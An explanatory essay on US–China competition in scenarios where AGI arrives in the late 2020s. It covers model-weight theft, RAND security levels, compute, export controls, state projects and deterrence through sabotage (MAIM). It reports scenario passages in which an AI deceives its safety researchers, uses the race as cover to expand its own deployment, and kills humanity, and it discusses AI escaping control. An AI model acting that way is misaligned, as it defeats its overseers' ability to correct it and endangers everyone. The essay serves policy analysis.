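# Security and geopolitics in late-2020s AGI scenarios: theft, compute, state control and the US–China race

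## The scenarios and the terms they use

Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have published several detailed accounts of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive in the late 2020s. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at the level of skilled people, and superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. These accounts set the arrival of AGI within a contest between the United States and China, so they cover espionage, chip exports and government control of private laboratories as well as the technology. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most figures for that contest. It starts in mid-2025, goes month by month through 2027, and reaches superintelligence that December in one of its two endings.

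### What kind of forecast this is

A scenario forecast is a single story about the future, with dates and quantities, that its authors think likely. *Our first project*, the AI Futures Project post that launched *AI 2027*, uses the term and explains that the group wanted to work events out step by step instead of arguing about abstractions such as doom and utopia.

The AI Futures Project is a small research nonprofit founded by Daniel Kokotajlo. In August 2021 he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a forerunner of *AI 2027*, and promised a sequel. OpenAI then hired him, which limited what he could speculate about in public. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author and blogger Scott Alexander, Kokotajlo broke with OpenAI in mid-2024 and set up the project to write the sequel. The other authors are Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative;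 Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher; and Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard.

They wrote the first period, asked what would happen next, and continued this way until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises (role-played simulations of a crisis) and comments from more than 100 people informed the result.

The *AI 2027* authors' modal year for AGI, the single year they thought most probable, was 2027. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50 percent chance of existing, were later. This happens when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. If someone gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and spreads most of the rest over the following two decades, the mode is 2027 but the median is well into the 2030s. At the time of publication, Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder",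 which *AI 2027* places in March 2027, was 2030. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he said that the timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that this median had moved later by publication. The authors added a note about mode and median to the website in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings.

Lifland also described a trade-off between detail and likelihood. For example, five independent events with a 60 percent chance each will all happen only about 8 percent of the time. A story made entirely of best guesses is therefore very unlikely to come true as written, and AI 2027 doesn't claim otherwise. Its account up to the end of 2026 is based on extrapolated trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and AI 2027 allows that progress from there to AI that surpasses all humans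 could be about five times faster or slower.

The scenario is not advice either. Its authors made their recommendations later, in a July 2026 essay that, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), calls for delaying superintelligence to 2040 through a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (2024), by contrast, is an argument in essay form. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures that depend on whether Washington tightens its policy towards China, without claiming that either is more likely.

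### Weights, secrets and compute

A trained AI model is stored as a file of learned numbers, called its *weights*, and anyone who has the file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, explains why a thief would want it. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million in computing alone, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The file's size helps the defender somewhat, because a leading model takes up terabytes and is hard to copy unnoticed.

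*Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished methods for building and training models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, call them "insights" and point out that they sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads all at once. Some of the most valuable are small enough to leak in a conversation at a party. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, the security supplement to *AI 2027*, sets about 1 kilobyte of useful secrets against 2 terabytes of weights. (He calls that a factor of around a million; his own figures give about two billion.)

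Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, but that model becomes outdated. A stolen method can improve every later model if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Rivals can benefit from a model without stealing it. *Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, without access to its weights. Some developers also release *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone may download.

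*Compute* is the computing power of specialized AI chips. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications; training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They usually measure a stock of chips in *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the power of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. In the story, the leading American company has 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, for which it has spent $100 billion. A *compute share* is the part of the world's AI compute that a country or company uses. A country's share depends on whether chips are counted by owner or by location, so chips that a Chinese company owns in Malaysia could be counted toward either country's share.

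*Export controls* are US and allied limits on selling China advanced chips and the machines for making them. In *AI 2027*, they are the main reason China has less compute, and China gets around them in part by smuggling.

### RAND's five security levels

Nearly everyone who writes about the theft of AI models uses a scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the skill, staff, time and money behind them, then asked what a company would need to stop each class. A system at security level 3 (SL3), for instance, can probably stop attacks of the third class.

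| Level | Attacker it should stop | Comparable team | Time | Budget per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
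| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The levels are unevenly spaced, with the attacker's budget rising a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5, describing it only as a system that one could "plausibly" claim stops most operations at that level. The scale draws on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 methods of attack. The experts agreed far more about what weak attackers can do than about what states can do. SL3 covers an odd mix of attackers, including disgruntled senior researchers, who have little money but already have access.

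Weights and secrets need separate ratings, so Dean split the scale in two for *AI 2027*. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping an attacker of that class from stealing them within two months. The test for secrets is whether the attacker gets more than 1 of the 10 most important kilobytes from the past month. RAND made a similar split in 2026, so a company can be at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

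### Lag and the research progress multiplier

The *lag* is the number of months by which the best Chinese model trails the best American one. It depends on which models are compared. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a rival to OpenAI's o1, which had come out in December 2024. These release dates suggest a lag of one month. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably had something comparable in-house for some months before it released o1. Their six-month figure for 2026 compares China's best models with the leading American company's best models, released or not.

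The *research progress multiplier* is how many times faster algorithmic progress is with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The figure includes the time experiments take, which is why enormous amounts of AI labor produce modest multipliers. In the story, the leading company in March 2027 has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but its multiplier is 4.

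The multiplier covers only algorithms, which by the paper's estimate account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more chips, which do not arrive any faster, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up total progress by roughly (10 + 1) ÷ 2, or 5.5 times. The multiplier is also a relative speed and does not measure how much is left to discover. If human researchers would take five to ten years to use up the methods that halve training costs every year, research at a multiplier of 100 would use them up in 18 to 37 days.

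### *AI 2027* up to its branch point

AI 2027 uses invented companies. OpenBrain is the leading US company, three to nine months ahead of its domestic competitors. DeepCent is the leading Chinese company and represents companies such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. OpenBrain's successive models are called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on.

In early 2026 Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 1.5. OpenBrain's security is at SL2 and reaches SL3 by the middle of the year. By then China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, from smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier. DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader, who has long distrusted software companies, begins to nationalize AI research. The companies start to pool their findings, and over 80 percent of new chips go to a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese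 intelligence plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. Its officers expect only one chance, so they have to decide whether to take Agent-1 or wait for a better model.

In AI 2027, the leading US AI company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-2 by January 2027. Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and the company keeps it in-house. In February, OpenBrain shows the model to the National Security Council and the Defense Department. Someone suggests nationalizing the company, but the president's advisers talk him out of it, and he settles for stricter security terms in its defense contract. China steals Agent-2 before those terms take effect. The White House then adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team, and the president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, China's leading AI company. The attacks do little damage because 40 percent of China's AI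 compute is by then inside the Tianwan zone, which is cut off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

In May the defense contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to have a security clearance within two months. Some foreigners, people with suspect politics and AI safety sympathizers lose their access or their jobs. One spy remains and keeps passing algorithmic secrets to Beijing. Britain's AI Security Institute had an agreement to see models before deployment, but it learns nothing because OpenBrain interprets "deployment" to mean only external release.

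By August AI does most of the research. OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10, with DeepCent two months behind. American companies have 70 percent of the world's compute, including OpenBrain's 20 percent, and China has 10 percent. The White House tightens export controls again and wiretaps OpenBrain's staff, which exposes the last spy. It also draws up plans in case the lead shrinks. One would use the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets a president direct private production for national defense, to give OpenBrain the data centers of trailing companies and raise its share of compute to 50 percent. Another is a Pentagon plan for physical strikes on Chinese data centers. Hawks in Beijing want action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC still makes over 80 percent of American AI chips. China also approaches American diplomats about arms control, without success.

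In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company's safety researchers find signs that it is deceiving them and ask for it to be shelved. In October someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. Amid the outcry, the government sets up a joint oversight committee with OpenBrain, which has to decide whether to stop Agent-4 or carry on, with DeepCent two months behind. The story splits at this decision into a "race" ending, in which AI kills humanity, and a "slowdown" ending, in which a small group of Americans keeps control of AI.

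### What the story depends on

A reader can accept some of these steps and reject others. The disputed ones come down to the following questions.

- Is AGI a contest between two states? In *AI 2027* Russia steals American secrets but has no serious project to use them in, while Europe, India and Israel can only call for a pause.
- Could China steal the weights of a leading American model? According to AI 2027's list of takeaways, no American project is on track to be secure against state thieves by 2027.
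- How far do Chinese models trail, and is the gap closing? The committee's dilemma in October 2027 comes from a lag of two months.
- Does compute decide who leads? Even with the stolen weights, DeepCent moves at half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly for want of chips.
- Would China merge its AI companies into one state-directed effort, and do its leaders think of AGI as a race at all?
- How far would Washington go in taking charge of an AI company? In the story it gets most of what it wants by contract, without nationalizing anything.
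- Would either country sabotage or bomb the other's data centers, or move against Taiwan, and would the threat of it hold both back? The authors expect such a race to end in war, a deal or what amounts to surrender.
- Does fear of losing to China keep companies and governments from slowing down when they have reason to think their AI is dangerous?

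## The case for expecting a close race between two states

Writers who expect the United States and China to race to AGI make much the same argument, though they disagree about who will win and what to do about it. They expect AI that speeds up AI research to turn a small lead into a large one, and they think a country with superintelligence could defeat any country without it. Each state therefore has to treat the other's progress as a threat, whatever the other intends.

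### Why a few months could matter

If a company's models make its research faster, it gets better models sooner, and those speed up its research again. A runaway version of this loop is called an *intelligence explosion*. Kokotajlo and colleagues' figures for August 2027 show how the loop can widen a lead. OpenBrain has a research progress multiplier of 25 and DeepCent has one of 10, so in one month OpenBrain makes 25 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress and DeepCent makes 10. At those rates, the gap grows by 15 months of ordinary research every month. DeepCent is two months behind on the calendar, but OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 over roughly those two months, so the gap already amounts to between 20 and 50 months of ordinary research.

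The lead would stop growing if the leader ran out of methods to discover, because the follower could then catch up, or if the follower learned the leader's methods as fast as the leader invented them. In *Why America Wins*, a blog post defending the scenario, the AI Futures Project says that algorithmic secrets leak all the time through published papers, poached staff and spies, and that this is why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. A compounding lead therefore requires either much better secrecy or research that produces new methods faster than they leak.

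Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the longest argument for the military step in "Situational Awareness", which he published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the claim of imminent AGI in "Situational Awareness" rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

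In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and stealth. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists could get through a century of military research in less than a decade. He expects such a lead to be decisive even against a nuclear-armed opponent, for example by making it possible to find the quietest submarines or build thousands of interceptors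 for every incoming missile. If AI improves fast enough, he thinks a lead of months might be enough, since superhuman hacking alone could shut down an opponent's forces.

But the coalition in 1991 had already built its weapons. A country with a new superintelligence would have little more than designs until its factories could build them, so the claim about months depends mostly on hacking. Aschenbrenner expects robots to eventually do the building, and he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress.

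Anthropic makes the more modest claim that a state could put a new AI capability into military use within weeks. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026 that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. With access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. This advantage already exists, but it is far smaller than the one Aschenbrenner has in mind.

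If a state that falls behind can't count on catching up later, it has strong reasons to race and to doubt any promise by its rival to stop. Aschenbrenner explains this doubt by comparison with nuclear arms control. The treaties of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither gained much by cheating. If both had given up all their warheads, one secret program could have overtaken everyone. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would carry the same risk.

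The case for a close race assumes that both governments believe in superintelligence. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks China's leaders mostly don't. His Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind while putting AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than the United States does. In *AI 2027*, Beijing changes its mind in mid-2026, and Aschenbrenner also expects China to "wake up" to AGI.

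### The AI Futures Project: a narrow lead based on compute

*Why America Wins* responds to readers who thought *AI 2027* underrated China. The AI Futures Project expects the best Chinese models to stay three to six months behind through 2028, though the lag in *AI 2027* shrinks to two months by August 2027. The project thinks China has excellent researchers and companies but too few chips.

TSMC makes the best AI chips in Taiwan using machines from the United States and its allies, and Washington has restricted China's access to those chips since 2022. The post estimates that the United States has about five times as much AI compute as China, even after accounting for smuggling and loopholes. It predicts that China will pool most of its chips in one national effort while American chips stay divided among rival companies. The leading American project would then have only one and a half to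 two times the compute of the Chinese one, which isn't enough to produce a lead of several years.

These assumptions are deliberately generous to China: American enforcement stays poor, China finishes pooling its chips by 2027, and American companies barely combine. If any of them is wrong, the American lead is wider. Alexander estimates a lead of one to two years because he starts from total national compute, in which he gives the United States a tenfold advantage.

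Some readers replied that China could make up for its lack of chips with talent. It has four times as many people as the United States and graduates twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States recruits from the whole world and that leaks even out differences in the two countries' methods. It also doubts that Chinese engineers get more out of each chip. DeepSeek's R1 seemed to show that they did, because early reports put the company's costs at $6 million, but later analysis put them nearer $1.6 billion.

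The paper relies most on the claim that researchers are of limited use without chips to test their ideas. In its model, a workforce 1,000 times larger, in which everyone is as good as the best human researchers, speeds up algorithmic progress only 25-fold. A Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent "barely even registers" by comparison, according to the paper.

It might, judging by their own numbers. If every doubling of the workforce helped equally, a 25-fold gain from a 1,000-fold increase would mean a gain of about 1.4 times per doubling, so two to four times the talent would make research 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. The true figure could be lower, because the workers in the model are also better than ordinary researchers, or higher, because the first doublings usually help most. Either way, the effect isn't obviously small compared with a compute advantage of 1.5 to 2 times.

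For readers who mainly want to beat China, the authors recommend enforcing the chip controls above everything else. They think a few hundred million dollars of enforcement could decide whether the United States has a slight lead that is almost gone by 2030 or a strong one that lasts to 2035 and beyond. They would rather see both countries stop racing, because they worry more about AI that nobody controls than about China. In the race ending of AI 2027, the American government spreads its most advanced AI through the military because of competition with China. The AI uses the same competition as an excuse for still wider deployment, and once it has enough robots, it kills everyone despite America's lead.

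*AI 2040: Plan A*, the group's July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence, sets out its preferred alternative. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, which would allow time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues were "not exactly de-growthers" and that people can benefit from the growth only if they avoid the risks.

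### Aschenbrenner: lax security and a government project

Aschenbrenner expects American companies to give China much of what it needs. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of Situational Awareness, he estimates that their unpublished methods could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, so two to four years of secret progress would be worth that much. He also thinks companies are running out of text to train on and will need new training methods to get past this, leaving anyone without those methods stuck. Because companies were already working on them in 2024, he considers it urgent to keep the methods secret, years before anyone would gain much from stealing weights.

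He predicted that the companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right, since he says an hour-long call would be enough to pass on a method. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research on its own. With that model, China could start its own intelligence explosion however far behind it had been, and it might skip precautions that an American project would take.

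Aschenbrenner argues that strict security is worthwhile even if it slows American research, because progress at 90 percent of full speed, kept secret, is better for the country than faster progress that China steals. A single company has less incentive to accept the slowdown, because it would fall behind its American competitors. He thinks secrecy is feasible because perhaps a few dozen people at a company need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and trading firms already protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour.

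He was much less sure than the AI Futures Project that chips would hold China back. He thought Chinese chips were only two to three times worse for the money than Nvidia's, which he considered good enough, and that electricity would limit the largest data centers. China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. Later figures support the AI Futures Project's view on chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps which projects that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

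Security is also the main reason Aschenbrenner expects the government to take over. One security expert told him that if China made stealing the weights its top priority, it would probably succeed whatever the company did. In *IV. The Project*, a later part of Situational Awareness, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He compares the likely course of events to early 2020, when officials dismissed Covid for weeks and then, within a month, shut down the country and spent trillions of dollars. He expects that frightening demonstrations of AI, or the discovery that Chinese spies had been inside the companies all along, would change minds in Washington.

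Aschenbrenner imagines AI companies working with the government roughly as Boeing or Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon, without having to become state property. AI companies, cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture, which the companies would join more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies would take part, and countries outside the alliance would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

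Aschenbrenner also defends the project on grounds of power and safety. He thinks a chief executive in sole control of superintelligence could overthrow the government, and he trusts courts, Congress and the military chain of command more than any company's board. He also expects competing companies to rush through the dangerous period, whereas a single project could pause for three months. He presents the government's takeover of AGI development as a forecast and admits that he isn't confident the government would do the job well. The Manhattan Project's forerunner, for example, gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, after months of waiting. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project using today's supply chains could bring Chinese-tampered components into its data centers, and that moving those supply chains to the United States would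 take years.

### Anthropic: two versions of 2028

In a paper published on May 14, 2026, Anthropic said it expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. It believes that the countries that build the most capable systems will shape the rules for using them, and that democracies should therefore stay ahead. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited how much they could do, but powerful AI might remove that limit. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data on a large scale.

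It warns that calling the competition a "race" can wrongly suggest that one side will eventually win for good. It describes a continuing contest over who has the most capable models, who adopts them fastest at home, whose technology the rest of the world uses, and who stays politically stable. Model quality matters most, but a country with slightly worse models could still come out ahead by using them more widely.

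Anthropic estimates that the US currently leads China by at least several months. It attributes the lead to compute and thinks it would be longer if Chinese companies weren't using smuggled chips, renting American chips in foreign data centers and distilling American models. On this view, the size of the lead in 2028 depends on whether Washington stops these practices.

In the good scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't get the equivalent of a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. The world economy comes to depend on American AI. The lead attracts allies and talent, which extend it further. It also gives Washington leverage over Beijing in negotiations, including those about AI.

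In the bad scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, but China puts AI to work in its economy and army faster than the United States does. Chinese military hackers get into more infrastructure around the world. American chips meet part of China's own needs, which frees older chips for export, and Huawei and Alibaba use them to fill data centers in poorer countries. Cheap, good-enough models then give Beijing influence over those markets.

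Anthropic therefore asks for tighter chip controls and better-funded enforcement, measures against distillation, and support for American AI exports. These policies would also handicap its Chinese competitors, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The two scenarios differ mainly in what the US government does. In the one where China falls two years behind, it hardly reacts, apart from spending more on its chip industry.

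The paper also argues that a close contest makes AI less safe, because companies would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate. Its evidence is about Chinese safety practices. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When a US government center tested models using a common method of bypassing safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These findings are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that American companies would become more careful if China fell further behind.

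### Would a wide lead make AI safer?

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both want the United States to have a wide lead. Aschenbrenner argues that an American project two years ahead could spend six months checking that its AI was under control and still be in front, while a project two months ahead would have no time to spare. He also argues that once China saw it had lost, the United States could offer it a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference in return for accepting limits. Anthropic, too, thinks talks with China on AI safety go best from a position of strength.

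However, an American lead over China would not give any one company a lead over its domestic competitors. In Anthropic's good scenario, a few American companies share the frontier. If one paused for six months, another might overtake it, even with China two years behind. This is one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for merging the companies. Anthropic's scenario keeps them separate, and none of the policies Anthropic asks for would slow the competition among them.

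China might also respond to a widening lead by trying harder to catch up. If Aschenbrenner is right that falling months behind could mean permanent defeat, a country two years behind has a strong incentive to steal or sabotage what it can while it still has a chance. He expects such attempts and hopes that the offer of a deal would prevent them. Alexander discusses a milder worry, that a growing gap would lead Beijing to move chip independence from roughly its fifth national priority to its first. He thinks that keeping the lead small now in order to have a larger one later is too clever a strategy.

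The AI Futures Project would make the deal with China before anyone builds superintelligence, while both sides still have something to bargain with. It also has a different fear about state control, which is that a small group could gain too much power. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the United States combines its leading AI projects under a committee of company executives and officials, much as Aschenbrenner recommends. The committee ends up with power over everyone else, and things go well largely because its members choose to use that power well. Plan A would instead spread power across more companies and countries, Axios reports.

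### If AGI comes later

*Why America Wins* forecasts an American lead on the assumption that an intelligence explosion comes in 2027 or 2028. The AI Futures Project concedes that if it comes in the 2030s instead, "China will be in a strong position." China's ability to build power plants quickly and its domestic chip industry would then matter more. The project thinks China could make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement of export controls stays mediocre. Strict enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment might delay China's independence in chips to the late 2030s.

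Anthropic is more skeptical about Chinese chips, finding little evidence that they will challenge American and allied ones. The AI Futures Project has moved its own dates both later and earlier. Its *AI 2040* has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing. The project expected a poorly defended American lead to have shrunk to almost nothing by that year. In November 2026, however, it titled a timelines update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An explosion that early would fall within the period in which the project expects the United States to lead.

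## Deterrence theory and security specialists' doubts

In *AI 2027*, the trailing country steals, spies and proposes talks, but it doesn't stop the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think a nuclear power would not let a rival pull ahead in this way. "Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that if a state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, a situation the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025. Several security scholars agree with them that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous but doubt that threats of sabotage would make it safer. Others doubt that the race has an end point at which one country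 wins.

### Why MAIM predicts a standoff

MAIM and *AI 2027* start from the same view of the technology. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say they think AI research that runs without people, which they call "intelligence recursion", could set off an intelligence explosion.

The leading state's rivals would then be in danger, because that state could either use its AI to develop weapons that overcome nuclear deterrence or lose control of the AI, which would threaten everyone. Promises wouldn't help much, since Russia, for instance, would hardly trust an American assurance that superintelligence was only for peaceful use.

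Hendrycks and Khoja also think AI projects are easy to attack. The data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to hide underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could fix some of this, but doing so would take time and money away from its research.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating attacks. Espionage comes first, because a saboteur has to know what to target. Covert sabotage follows, such as tampering with a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. A state could then openly hack a data center's cooling or power supply, and after that bomb the data center. If none of this worked, the conflict could spread beyond AI.

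Most of these steps also appear in *AI 2027*, as actions or plans, but they barely slow anyone down. According to MAIM, such attacks would succeed, or fear of them would keep a company like OpenBrain from handing its research over to AI.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack. But MAIM relies on acting first, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They want it to last only for some years, until states can verify each other's AI work, for example by checking where chips are and inspecting data centers. In the meantime, they want governments to make the steps of escalation clear and discuss their red lines. They also want governments to avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that rivals could take for an attempt to escape deterrence.

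In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney find it unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It is some of both. The prediction is that states will sabotage each other's AI and that this will lead to a stable standoff, but the sabotage could happen without the standoff.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the competition between the United States and China as a game. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. Adding AI-designed "wonder weapons" or the option of a preemptive strike makes the contest less stable. These results depend on the payoffs the model assumes, so they can't show that real governments see their choices this way,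 but they do show that mutual sabotage needn't be stable.

### Seeing the red line

A state that means to stop its rival in time has to know how far the rival has got. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that this is harder than MAIM assumes. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply.)

China might deliberately make its AI progress harder to detect. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas suggests that China could hide large clusters of chips in aluminum smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where their power use wouldn't stand out. He thinks the United States might not learn of major Chinese advances until one to two years after they happen. He bases this on what a weaker power would want to do and cites no past case of such a surprise.

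A delay of that length would make MAIM unworkable if the last stretch of progress is short. David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time to act. The last stretch in *AI 2027* takes about four months. That might be long enough for a rival to carry out an attack it had already prepared, but a government that learned of the progress a year later would be too late.

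The two countries' AI projects wouldn't be equally easy to spy on either. Much of Hendrycks and Khoja's case that states can spy on AI projects rests on poor security at the leading companies, most of which are American. If China can watch these companies and hide its own work, the threat of sabotage would restrain the United States more than China.

Critics also complain that MAIM lacks a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help. They add that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

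But a company can hand its research over to AI a little at a time, whereas the grid is either working or it isn't. OpenBrain does so over about a year and a half, and no single step would look to a spy like the start of an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to clarify the line by talking and, if talks fail, through early sabotage that serves as a warning, which works only if the other side understands it.

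### Whether sabotage would work and stay limited

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, criticized "Superintelligence Strategy" the same month it was published. Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats the objections. It argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible.

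That is a good argument against the most severe attacks on the ladder, but it matters less for hacking and tampering, which might need only one way in. These smaller attacks cause shorter delays, however. A company can repeat a spoiled training run, and it learns from the attack where its defenses are weak, so the saboteur has to keep finding new openings. The victim could also cut its computers off from outside networks, as China does in *AI 2027*.

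Even attacks that worked might not deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state which gives up its AI program under threat loses about as much as one whose rival destroys the program, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful. It would push the state toward less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection, and if the state refused to negotiate, everyone would know what it intended. This is a more modest claim than the original one, because the threat would slow the race without ending it. However, they also doubt that any state would carry on at all costs against such a response.

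MAIM's critics at RAND worry most that it would start a war. Each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, with much room for error, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja accept that danger but blame it on the pursuit of superintelligence. They think states would attack rival projects with or without a doctrine, and that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's work. If they are right, agreed steps and inspections would make a bad situation safer. But if leaders wouldn't otherwise consider such attacks, announcing a doctrine of sabotage could lead them to do so.

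Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM doesn't depend on *attribution*, meaning proof of who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage deters even when the saboteur stays hidden. But the victim still has to decide how to respond. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four groups who played the president's top security advisers during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI that had escaped control. A government whose best model failed in training for no clear reason would face the same problem, and might retaliate against the wrong country.

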